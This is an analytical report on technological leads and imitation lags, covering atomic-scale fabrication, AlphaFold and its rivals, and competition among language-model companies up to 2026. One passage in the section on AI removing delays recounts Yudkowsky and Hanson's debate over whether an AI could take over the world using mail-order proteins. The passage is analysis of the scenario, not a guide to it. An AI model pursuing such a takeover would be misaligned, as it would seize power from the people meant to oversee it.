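| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 45 | 49 | 92% |
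| Extend the other pair | 27 | 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | 163 | 163 | 100% |

Biostasis, a site about preserving people at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, concludes that these experiments largely vindicate Drexler against Smalley. The site has an interest in that conclusion, but the success rates do show that chemists can design around the sticking problem, at least in these reactions. It also says that nobody has built an assembler.

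The reliability demonstrated so far is far below what building an assembler would require. At the rates in the table, all four carbon steps succeed in a row about 70% of the time. Drexler's assembler arm has four million atoms, so building it two atoms at a time would take two million steps. An even chance of finishing without a mistake would require a failure rate of about one in three million per step, whereas the 163 successes in a row could have happened with a failure rate as high as about 2%.

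Correcting errors would relax this requirement, and Blue and colleagues did find and remove a stray silicon atom. Speed is a harder limit, since two million steps would take almost four years even at one step a minute without a break. The equipment also needs a vacuum and temperatures of −196°C or below, and the operator has to move to a fresh tool after each transfer. A cell, by contrast, makes many copies of a protein at once, in water and at ordinary temperatures.

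### What would come first, and who would have it

Both routes are likely to produce useful things long before a nanofactory. Protein designers are already working on vaccines, sensors and enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions). Better motors and small assembly lines for particular chemicals could follow. The probe route might first produce parts for quantum computers or very small electronic devices. These products fit Hanson's "Atomic Precision" scenario, and none would let its maker do without suppliers.

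Many laboratories share methods for designing proteins. Teams at Washington and Stanford publish theirs, and the 2026 walker came from a collaboration between groups in Europe, Canada and Australia. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a review from May 2026, reports that new protein design tools are appearing quickly. A group that kept its discoveries secret would have to outpace all this public work.

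The probe route is more concentrated. The paper by Blue and colleagues has 58 authors, all at CBN, which gets its money from the Canadian government and a banknote printer. Other laboratories have yet to show how quickly they can repeat its results. For now, CBN publishes its methods in detail, and others are working on related problems. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that can move individual molecules. In *中国原子级制造*, a news report on atomic-scale manufacturing in China, Sun (2026) says a facility led by Nanjing University can generate more than a thousand new kinds of artificial molecule in five minutes. A physicist there expects industrial use to take off within ten years. His forecast also covers chip-making and thin optical films, so it isn't a forecast of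 self-copying factories.

Nanotechnology therefore seems much more likely to start gradually than with a single laboratory suddenly producing a nanofactory. The later step, to molecular machines that can make nearly all the parts of more machines like themselves, could still be abrupt. Rivals would probably see it coming, because it requires years of visible progress in motors, stiff materials and error correction, but they might not know who was closest.

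### Whether AI could remove the delay

Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, mainly because it would be very hard to design and debug. Drexler also expects design to be the bottleneck, and thinks AI will determine how quickly nanotechnology develops. If AI could do years of design work in a few days, Yudkowsky's reason would be much weaker.

Laboratory work would still take time. Suppose each generation of machines takes a year to develop: nine months to design and three to build and test. AI that designs a hundred times faster would cut this to just over three months. Five generations would then take about fifteen months instead of five years. If all the competitors had this AI, they would all speed up, but if only one had it, that one would finish the fifth generation nearly four years ahead of rivals that had started level with it.

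AI can shorten the laboratory stage too, as the Oak Ridge system suggests. It could prepare samples, run experiments overnight and learn from each failure. But accurate simulations of large molecules are slow, and someone has to build the automated laboratory first, using equipment from ordinary suppliers.

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about an extreme version of this in 2008. Yudkowsky asked why an AI would need more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world, since ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, are already fairly general molecular factories. Hanson replied that this assumed extraordinary intelligence, because a week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

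The protein results so far support Hanson's view, because researchers with excellent design software still need many rounds of experiments to make a walker take controlled steps. They are weaker evidence about what an AI far better than any researcher could do. Such an AI would also provide the intelligence to automate a whole factory, which Hanson thought genie nanotech lacked. A project that alone had such an AI might not need nanotechnology to get ahead. Drexler now thinks similarly: "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary." He expects advances in robotics and automated research to have broadly similar effects.

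## How long AlphaFold's lead in protein structure prediction lasted

Drexler credits AlphaFold, which Google's AI company DeepMind built, with reopening the protein route to nanotechnology. AlphaFold's lead is also unusually well documented, because biologists have compared rival prediction systems in a blind contest every two years since 1994.

### The task and the contest

Knowing a protein's three-dimensional shape gives biologists a much better idea of what the protein does and which drugs might bind to it. Finding the shape by experiment routinely takes months, whereas reading the protein's sequence of amino acids from a genome costs a few cents (Nielsen 2023, *How is AI impacting science?*). Structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence.

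The contest is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Its organisers look for proteins whose shapes experimenters are about to determine and give the sequences to competitors, who submit predictions before the experimental results are public. More than 100 research centres entered the latest round (CASP, 2026).

The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the prediction over the measured shape and finds what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and bonded carbon atoms sit about 1.5 ångströms apart.) GDT is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 50%, 70%, 90% and 98% scores 77. As a rough guide, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that random predictions score about 20, those with roughly the right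 overall shape about 50, and those with nearly every detail right more than 90.

### DeepMind's entries in 2018 and 2020

The best CASP scores hardly moved for about ten years before 2012, according to AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). They then began to rise, and by 2016 the winner averaged about 40 in the hardest category, proteins unlike any whose shape was known. DeepMind first entered in 2018 and averaged about 58, according to the blogger automatic-ally's reading of AlQuraishi's graph (*Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, 2018). The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, improved at the field's recent rate, which implies an average of about 50.

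AlQuraishi described the result as roughly "two CASPs in one". The field had been gaining about ten points every two years, so a lead of eight points equaled a little over a year and a half of progress.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in the same category and had a median score of 92.4 across all proteins. It made the best prediction for 88 of 97 proteins, compared with about a third for the first AlphaFold. Nielsen gives typical errors of 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 for the next-best method. CASP's organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains, and AlQuraishi agreed. He thought the remaining harder cases, such as groups of proteins bound together, needed engineering more than new science.

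AlphaFold 2 arrived about four years ahead of the earlier trend. At the previous rate of five points a year, the rise in score from 58 to 87 would have taken almost six years, but it took two. AlQuraishi had expected most proteins to score above 90 only in the late 2020s, and by that standard the system was seven or eight years early. Both figures are much smaller than the thousands of years that AI Impacts found for nuclear weapons, but the result astonished specialists, and Yudkowsky cited it against Christiano's expectation of smooth progress.

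AlQuraishi also noticed that the runner-up in 2020 had reached about the level he had expected of the field in 2022. He later attributed much of the academics' progress between the 2018 and 2020 contests to ideas from the first AlphaFold. DeepMind's lead grew even though its rivals were using its ideas to improve faster than before.

### What DeepMind added to published work

Both AlphaFolds depend on coevolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often has to be matched by a mutation in the other for the protein to stay stable. A program can compare the sequences of thousands of related proteins and infer that positions that change together are close in space. Carlos Outeiral (2026), a computational biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, traces the idea to 1994 in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*. Academic groups made it work in the 2010s.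 David Jones, who led one of those groups, co-wrote DeepMind's paper on its 2018 entry, Senior, Evans and colleagues' *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*.

Most earlier programs predicted only whether two amino acids touched. In 2018 DeepMind's network estimated how likely each possible distance between them was. The team turned these estimates into a smooth function that scored possible protein shapes, then used a standard optimisation method to find the shape with the lowest score.

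Jinbo Xu, an academic, had independently published a method for predicting distances a few weeks before the results came out. Zhang's group still predicted contacts but had better software for turning them into a shape. AlQuraishi thought combining Xu's method with Zhang's might have brought a similar gain by 2020, but the groups had worked separately and largely in secret. They resembled the rivals in Kokotajlo's toy model, who would have overtaken the leader if they had pooled their ideas.

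AlphaFold 2 changed the method much more. Earlier systems reduced the related sequences to statistics about pairs of positions, whereas AlphaFold 2 processes the sequences directly. It keeps one table for the sequences and another for pairs of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each to correct the other. It then converts the result into three-dimensional coordinates and can feed these back through the network up to three more times. DeepMind trained the whole system together, so training adjusted every stage to reduce errors in the final shape.

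Other researchers had published several of AlphaFold2's components. AlQuraishi and a group including John Ingraham had each trained a network end to end to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, though with less evolutionary information and much worse results. At about the same time as DeepMind, a Facebook team developed a network that read sets of related sequences. The roughly 170,000 known structures used for training were public. Even so, AlQuraishi wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that the system contained the equivalent of six or seven solid machine-learning papers.

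Neither computing power nor data explains much of the lead. Outeiral estimates that training AlphaFold 2 took the equivalent of about 50,000 hours on a single high-end chip, or about $80,000 at 2026 prices. Nielsen reports that OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, slightly outperformed the first AlphaFold even when trained on only 1,000 structures. AlQuraishi gave most of the credit to the people involved and to DeepMind's organisation, where experienced researchers worked full time on one goal, whereas university groups trained students and competed for individual credit. Other groups would find it hard to copy such a team, but they can use its ideas once it explains them.

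### How rivals caught up with AlphaFold 2

In 2018 DeepMind released no code, but it gave two talks detailed enough for other groups to start reproducing its results immediately. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington produced a similar system, trRosetta, in 2019. After the 2020 contest DeepMind gave only a vague outline of its method, and AlQuraishi complained that its presentation "barely resembled a methods talk".

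Baker's laboratory used that outline, along with ideas of its own, to build RoseTTAFold. The laboratory released a preprint in June 2021, about seven months after DeepMind's announcement. RoseTTAFold was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. In mid-July DeepMind published its full method and the code for running AlphaFold 2. AlQuraishi, who reviewed the papers, says DeepMind had planned the release well before, though some people assumed that RoseTTAFold had prompted it.

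Once DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, people could use it without having to replicate it. Outeiral recalls that within days users found they could get it to predict how two proteins fit together, which DeepMind had not designed it to do. OpenFold's developers rebuilt the training code, which the release did not include.

AlQuraishi estimated that academics would have needed at least five or six years to reach AlphaFold 2's level on their own. His first guess had been ten years, and a friend's had been two, so the figure is very uncertain. But if it is roughly right, knowing that the problem could be solved and hearing an outline of the solution saved Baker's group several years. Governments were in a similar position after August 1945, when they knew that an atomic bomb worked, but unlike followers in protein prediction, they also needed uranium plants.

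DeepMind did not enter the 2022 contest, where the leading groups mostly built on AlphaFold 2. In the 2024 round, most groups predicting protein complexes (several proteins bound together) relied mainly on DeepMind's software, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. In 2026, a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the best of their results.

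Predictions for single protein chains are now almost as accurate as they can be. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that in 2024 at least one entrant predicted each overall fold correctly, and Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see barely any room to improve predictions of a protein's backbone. DeepMind's lead on this task would therefore have shrunk even if it had kept its code secret, since a score of 92 out of 100 leaves only eight points for improvement.

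### AlphaFold 3 and the open models

DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. The model predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and drugs. *Nature* published a detailed description of the method, but the developers withheld the code. After protests, they released it later that year under a licence that prohibited commercial use.

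Other teams rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from its description. The start-up Chai Discovery had described its version, Chai-1, by October 2024. In November, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 along with its code, trained model and data, and reported that it was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Outeiral was less generous, saying that within a year several models were "90% there".

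The remaining 10% took much longer. In October 2025, a consortium led by AlQuraishi launched OpenFold3, which companies can use for free (Science News, *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*). It was slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on single proteins and trailed it by much more on antibodies, according to a summary of its technical report in Neurosnap's *OpenFold3*. Antibodies are immune-system proteins that bind to specific targets, and many valuable drugs are antibodies. Their structures are hard to predict because the body shuffles and mutates their sequences to make them as varied as possible, which leaves little coevolution from which to infer structure.

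Open models overtook AlphaFold 3 on antibodies in the spring and summer of 2026. Tamarind Bio, which sells access to such models, ran three of them for *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*. On one standard set, the three models found an acceptable fit between antibody and target in 67–76% of cases, compared with a published 48% for AlphaFold 3. On a stricter set, AlphaFold 3 scored 61% and one of the three scored slightly lower.

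AlphaFold 3's lead lasted about six months on general benchmarks and about two years on antibodies. An average over many tasks can hide a lead on the specific task a drug company cares about.

### What outsiders can tell about IsoDDE

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that it has not released publicly. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at placing drug-like molecules on the proteins that differ most from the training examples. On a difficult set of antibodies, IsoDDE reportedly produced 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1.

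The 27-page technical report gives results but hardly any method. In a *Nature* news article that Scientific American reprinted as *'An AlphaFold 4'* (2026), AlQuraishi said that the advance deserved comparison with a new generation of AlphaFold and that "we know nothing of the details". Outeiral calls it "AlphaFold 3.5". Diego del Alamo, a biologist at the drug company Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had been seeking access to drug companies' private structures, so outsiders could not tell whether its lead came from a better model or better data. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data had mattered much, because his own team was still making gains with public data.

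Some evidence for Corso's view appeared five months later. The OpenDDE Project's *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) describes an open model trained on public collections, with no experimental structures from after September 2021. The developers report that it reaches IsoDDE's published accuracy on several benchmarks, although their own comparison on antibodies still shows IsoDDE ahead. They made a central part of AlphaFold 3's design three times as wide and trained the model for about 414,000 chip-hours. At the hourly price in Outeiral's estimate for AlphaFold 2, the training would cost around $660,000.

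OpenDDE's developers do not claim that it matches IsoDDE on drug-like molecules, where IsoDDE's results had impressed AlQuraishi most. They found that a model's accuracy in fitting proteins together was a poor predictor of its accuracy in fitting drugs to proteins.

The table compares the four leads. The dates for trRosetta and Chai-1 are approximate, and none of the rivals matched the leader on every measure.

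| System | Announced | What rivals could learn at first | First close rival | Imitation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | December 2018 | Detailed talks | trRosetta, 2019 | Up to a year |
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | A vague outline | RoseTTAFold, June 2021 | 7 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | Full method, no code | Chai-1 and Boltz-1, autumn 2024 | 5–6 months |
| IsoDDE | February 2026 | Results only | OpenDDE, July 2026 | 5 months, for antibodies |

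Publishing AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021 eliminated the lag, because anyone could then run the model. When the leader didn't publish code, a close rival usually appeared within about half a year, however much the leader had explained. Explanations may still have mattered. The field had far more money and skilled people in 2026 than in 2020, which may have helped rivals catch up even when the leader explained little. Copying a description of AlphaFold 3 also gave several teams a shared starting point for their next models.

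The five-month figure for IsoDDE's lead may also be too low, because it measures how long rivals took to approach a result published in February. Isomorphic has made other versions for its partners using different data, and may have improved the system since, so outsiders can't tell how far ahead it is now.

### What the lead bought

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind used it to build a free database of predicted structures, which now holds about 215 million and which Isomorphic says has more than three million users. Biologists are still adding to the database. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues added models of proteins from 2,812 viruses, made with AlphaFold 2 and its extension for protein complexes.

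The commercial rewards went to Isomorphic. It has agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions. In May 2026 it raised a further $2.1 billion (*Isomorphic Labs secures $2.1 Billion funding*, press release carried by AAP).

DeepMind and Isomorphic seem to have some of what Hanson called cumulative advantage, in which early wins help a firm win again. They produced the leading system in 2018, 2020, 2024 and 2026. But their lead over the nearest rival did not grow from one system to the next. Outeiral observes that AlphaFold 2 was a side project, while its successors have made only marginal gains with orders of magnitude more investment. He attributes this to their reliance on coevolution, which carries little information about antibodies and none about drugs.

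A structure predictor also does little to help anyone invent a better predictor, so the feedback that Yudkowsky called recursivity is weak. It occurs only through training on predicted structures. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 partly on the model's own most confident predictions, and developers now routinely use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Because DeepMind published its predictions, this feedback helped its rivals too. In one stage of OpenDDE's training, 38% of the examples came from collections of experimental structures, and most of the rest were predictions by AlphaFold and similar models.

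Outeiral expects less sharing in future. He predicts that ideas will move slowly between well-funded biotechnology companies, because many operate where courts enforce noncompete agreements and because they care more about patents than publications. If he is right, the lags in the table will get longer, and the field will make less progress for the money it spends.

### From accurate predictions to useful drugs

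In 2020 AlQuraishi expected AlphaFold 2 to change drug discovery very little in the short term. Most of the cost of a drug comes after chemists find a promising molecule, when they have to learn what it does in cells, animals and people. Chemists also often need the shape of a protein with a drug attached, at a precision AlphaFold 2 did not reach. More than five years after the 2020 contest, Isomorphic's clinical trials were still "on the horizon".

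Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including two to find the molecule, and a new structure predictor halves those two years. Development now takes nine years. A rival that gets an equally good predictor six months later and starts then will also finish six months later. The leader keeps its six-month lead through nine years of work, but the very large accuracy gap of 2020 produces only a small difference in when the two drugs are finished.

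Patents can make even a small lead last, because the first company to file can keep others from selling the same molecule for about twenty years. This could make one drug very profitable, but rivals may find another molecule that acts on the same protein, and there are thousands of other proteins to work on.

### The steps from a better predictor to a wider lead

To turn a slightly better predictor into a lead in nanotechnology, a laboratory would first have to use it to design better proteins. Designers usually have one program propose a shape, another choose a sequence that should fold into it, and a predictor check the result. Outeiral says that using AlphaFold 2 as the checker raised the success rate of designs about tenfold within months. But the most popular programs for the first two steps, RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, came from Baker's laboratory. DeepMind's lead in prediction did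 not give it the lead in design, because everyone could use AlphaFold 2.

Rivals in protein design have stayed close since then. Within a few months of one another, four companies independently reported AI systems that could design working antibodies. In October 2026 the University of Washington announced another open design model that outperforms its predecessors, according to UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026).

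Keeping a slightly better checker secret might not help much either. If it raises the share of designs that work from 10% to 15%, the leader gets about fourteen working designs from a batch of 96 and its rival gets about ten, but each may need only one. The advantage matters more for very hard design problems. If one design in a thousand works for the rival and 1.5 in a thousand work for the leader, their chances of finding at least one in a batch of 96 are about 9% and 13%, though the rival can make up the difference by testing 50% more designs.

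The laboratory then has to make the proteins and measure what they do, which can take months. A lead could start to grow at this stage, because a company can keep the results private and use them to train its next model. Public projects could close the resulting gap. OpenBind, based at Britain's national synchrotron, plans to publish a couple of thousand new structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules every week, along with measurements of how strongly they bind.

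Nanotechnology would also need proteins that move, and even the best predictors offer little help with motion. They mostly give one still picture of a protein, and Outeiral sees no real progress in predicting the range of shapes it moves through. They also make mistakes that suggest they represent physics poorly. When researchers altered a protein on the computer so that bulky amino acids filled the pocket where a small molecule normally sits, four leading models still placed the molecule there. A laboratory with the best predictor would therefore have to work out motion largely by experiment, as its rivals would, before moving on to the later generations of machines that Drexler describes.

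Secrecy could make a large difference over several steps. Suppose there are five steps, each takes two years at first, and the leader starts six months early. If each completed step cuts the time needed for the next by 10% and the leader shares nothing, the leader finishes in about 8.2 years. A rival that gets no speedup takes ten years, so the lead grows from six months to about 2.3 years. If the rival can copy each improvement within six months, it has the improvement in time for its own next step, and the lead stays at six months. Rivals came close to AlphaFold 3 in about six months, but they had a full description of its method.

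## How quickly rival companies match a new language model

Companies that build large language models match one another's advances about as fast as the protein laboratories did. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The imitation lag is the time between one company's achievement and a rival's first comparable one. Its length depends on which test the rival has to pass, and on whether one counts from the day a company has a model or the day the company announces it.

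### GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1

In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, which could write fluent prose and perform many tasks from a few examples. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study of nine similar models, dates the first better model, DeepMind's Gopher, to December 2020, seven months later. But DeepMind did not publish Gopher for another year, so outsiders at the time would have measured a lag of about eighteen months. Meta was the first to share an equally good model with other researchers, releasing OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3.

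OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. That December, Google announced Gemini Ultra and reported that it had beaten GPT-4 by 90.0% to 87.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, when each model's score was based on 32 worked answers per question. In the usual version of the test, where a model sees five examples and answers once, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 86.4%. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which scored 86.8% on the usual version. Later that month it took first place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. Rivals therefore took nine months to match GPT-4 by Google's preferred method, and twelve by the usual version of MMLU and by Chatbot Arena.

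OpenAI's o1 was its first reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which solved 79.8% of the problems from an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the full o1. R1 did slightly worse than o1 on graduate-level science. It came out four months after the o1 preview and less than seven weeks after the full version.

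DeepSeek also explained how it had trained R1. It gave an ordinary language model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model tried each problem several times, and the training adjusted it towards the attempts that did better than the average for that problem. In an experimental version, this training alone raised the score on the mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. Any company that had not yet worked out OpenAI's method could now read about one that worked and download the finished model.

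Measured from publication to publication, the lag fell from eighteen months to twelve and then to four. If we use the date when DeepMind had Gopher instead of its publication date, the lags are seven, twelve and four months, which is not a steady decline.

### Matching results in 2026

By 2026 the companies were using their models to try to solve famous open problems in mathematics. These problems show more clearly than exam scores whether a rival has matched a result, because the rival has either proved the theorem or not.

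In May 2026 OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* says the result came from a straightforward query to a chatbot. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then tried the problem on his own company's model, Mythos. Zvi reports in *AI #170* that Mythos could solve it too, sometimes with OpenAI's argument and sometimes with a different one. A version of Mythos had been in limited use since April, so it could probably have disproved the conjecture first if Anthropic had tried the problem sooner.

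In a paper dated 25 October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to decide whether a set of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. According to Fortnow and Gasarch's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by 28 October Anthropic had released its own paper and two human researchers had posted simpler proofs. Anthropic and both researchers could read OpenAI's paper before releasing their own work.

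The closest finish, on 23 November, concerned the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Both combine the same products of entries, but the determinant subtracts some of them while the permanent adds them all. Computers calculate determinants quickly, but in the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that permanents require a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size (VP ≠ VNP). Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, call the proof of this conjecture the most important result of the year in their field, at least for now.

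Anthropic posted a 70-page proof of the algebraic version of P≠NP by an internal version of Claude, and OpenAI posted a 30-page proof by an unnamed internal model 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to the times in 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Both companies supplied versions that a computer can check. Anthropic proved that, for a table with n rows, the number of steps grows at least as fast as an exponential of (log n)^(4/3). OpenAI proved a slightly weaker result, with an exponent of 5/4.

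In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes both proofs as a difficult compression step followed by diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Each proof also draws on the other company's earlier work. OpenAI's paper credits one of its methods to a result Claude had produced in October, according to WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026), and Anthropic's paper cites an OpenAI manuscript.

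| Achievement | First shown | First comparable rival | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Gopher, trained by December 2020 | Cottier's comparison | 7 months (18 to publication) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | MMLU and users' votes | 12 months |
| o1 preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Competition mathematics | 4 months |
| Exponential-time hypothesis refuted | OpenAI, October 2026 | Anthropic | Same result | About 3 days |
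| VP ≠ VNP proved | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI | Same result | Under 4 hours between releases |

The last two rows are not directly comparable with the first three, because building a new model takes months, while running an existing one on a new problem may take hours. The last two rows are also a favourable selection. On 6 October OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 problems, and nobody has published how many of them Anthropic's models could have solved. A fair test would give both companies' models the same long list of problems.

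Comparisons of whole models also show a close race. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, OpenAI led almost unchallenged for three years, most insiders thought Anthropic had moved ahead in late 2025 and early 2026, and the contest then became "too close to call". At the end of 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

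### What papers and staff carry

OpenAI's three early leading models were GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, and it published less about the second and third than about the first. Its GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and design and the mixture of text used to train it. OpenAI left these details out of its GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety. For o1, it showed that scores rose when the model had more time to train or think, but did not explain the training. DeepSeek still took less time to match o1 than Anthropic took to match GPT-4. Similarly, rivals came close to matching AlphaFold 2 within months of hearing only an outline of how it worked.

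Cottier distinguishes between two uses of published work: incremental research, in which a group makes its own changes to known methods and ends up with a model of similar quality, and replication, in which it deliberately copies a particular model. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of his study, finds that incremental research was the main route to a GPT-3-like model until May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3. Researchers could then obtain Meta's model instead of building their own. Cottier found that lack of computing power held followers back most, followed by lack of engineering skill. He expected the pattern to change for later models.

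Papers seldom describe the experiments that failed or the settings that make a month-long training run collapse. People take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Dario Amodei, who had directed OpenAI's research, left to help found Anthropic, which matched GPT-4 three years later. Outeiral expects noncompete agreements to slow the spread of ideas between biotechnology firms, but they can do little to slow it between OpenAI and Anthropic, because both have their headquarters in California, where most such agreements are unenforceable.

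### Suppliers, customers and distillation

Rival laboratories buy from many of the same companies. A faster chip from Nvidia, or better software for linking thousands of chips, is available to every customer who can pay. These improvements help the whole field without passing on any one laboratory's secrets. Sharing a supplier of training data is riskier, because a laboratory's orders reveal which skills it is trying to improve. In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy almost half of Scale AI, which prepared training examples for several laboratories. Reuters reported that Google planned to stop using Scale AI after the deal. Google's orders might have shown Meta what Google's researchers were working on.

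A company can also learn from a rival's stronger model by distillation. It sends that model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company's model gains much of the stronger model's skill at those questions, but the company doesn't get the rival's parameters or training method.

DeepSeek's experiments suggest how much effort this saves. The company used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples, then trained smaller models from other companies on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the competition problems. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error, as it had trained R1, the model solved 47%.

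OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting exchanges, and reported that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day.

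A follower cannot start distillation until it has access to the leader's model, so the leader can prevent it by keeping the model private. Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for overtaking, because a developer that trains only on another model's answers will tend to copy its mistakes and needs some progress of its own to move ahead.

### Knowing that something works

Sometimes a rival learns only that something is possible. After August 1945, the Soviet leadership knew that an atomic bomb could be built, though it also had spies. A dispute in September 2026 shows how this kind of knowledge spreads between AI companies.

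The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether solutions to the equations can break down, meaning that a tiny part of the fluid begins to move infinitely fast. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Alpöge announced they had resolved several closely related problems with help from various AI models. Twelve hours later, Quanta Magazine reports, OpenAI announced it had found a breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had started work after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

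Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard more than this. He and Alpöge had made their main progress in August, and according to Scientific American, he wrote that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI before they could publish. Altman answered that the two approaches appeared to be different. OpenAI also said it had not looked at the two mathematicians' data, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If that data did help, a rival's employee gave OpenAI useful information by using its products.

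Even a rumour of a competitor's success would have been valuable. Aaronson describes OpenAI's effort as 10,000 AI agents using millions of dollars' worth of computing, and a company is more willing to spend that much on a problem if it believes a competitor's AI has just solved it. Both groups also relied heavily on published work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba, so they started from much the same place.

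Outsiders who use the same model can produce results even closer together. Scientific American describes two papers on a specialised question in quantum cryptography that appeared almost simultaneously after separate researchers had asked the same AI about it.

### How falling costs help both followers and leaders

A follower can sometimes match the leader without learning its secrets, by waiting until the same capability costs less. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of getting more out of each unit of computing power. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer, including the leader, reach a higher level with its existing budget.

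Suppose a new capability costs $1 billion to train and only the leader can pay. If the cost falls threefold a year, a company with $100 million can afford the capability after about 25 months. By then the leader's $1 billion buys ten times as much effective computing as before, so the leader still has ten times as much as the follower. If the cost fell tenfold a year, the follower would wait only twelve months, but the ratio of effective computing would be the same. This is why Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the largest investors to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers to reach them later.

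Estimates vary widely on how quickly the cost of a given level of performance falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Cottier and colleagues, who found that prices may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found a fall of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and about 3.2-fold on another.

All of these figures are for running a model, and the cost of training one may fall at a different rate. They show how soon customers can afford an old capability, but are weaker evidence of how soon a new competitor can build it. A company that needs only last year's capabilities can often rent a model for very little or run one on its own machines. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the research group Epoch AI's review of its own work, reported that the best open models that can run on a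 home graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

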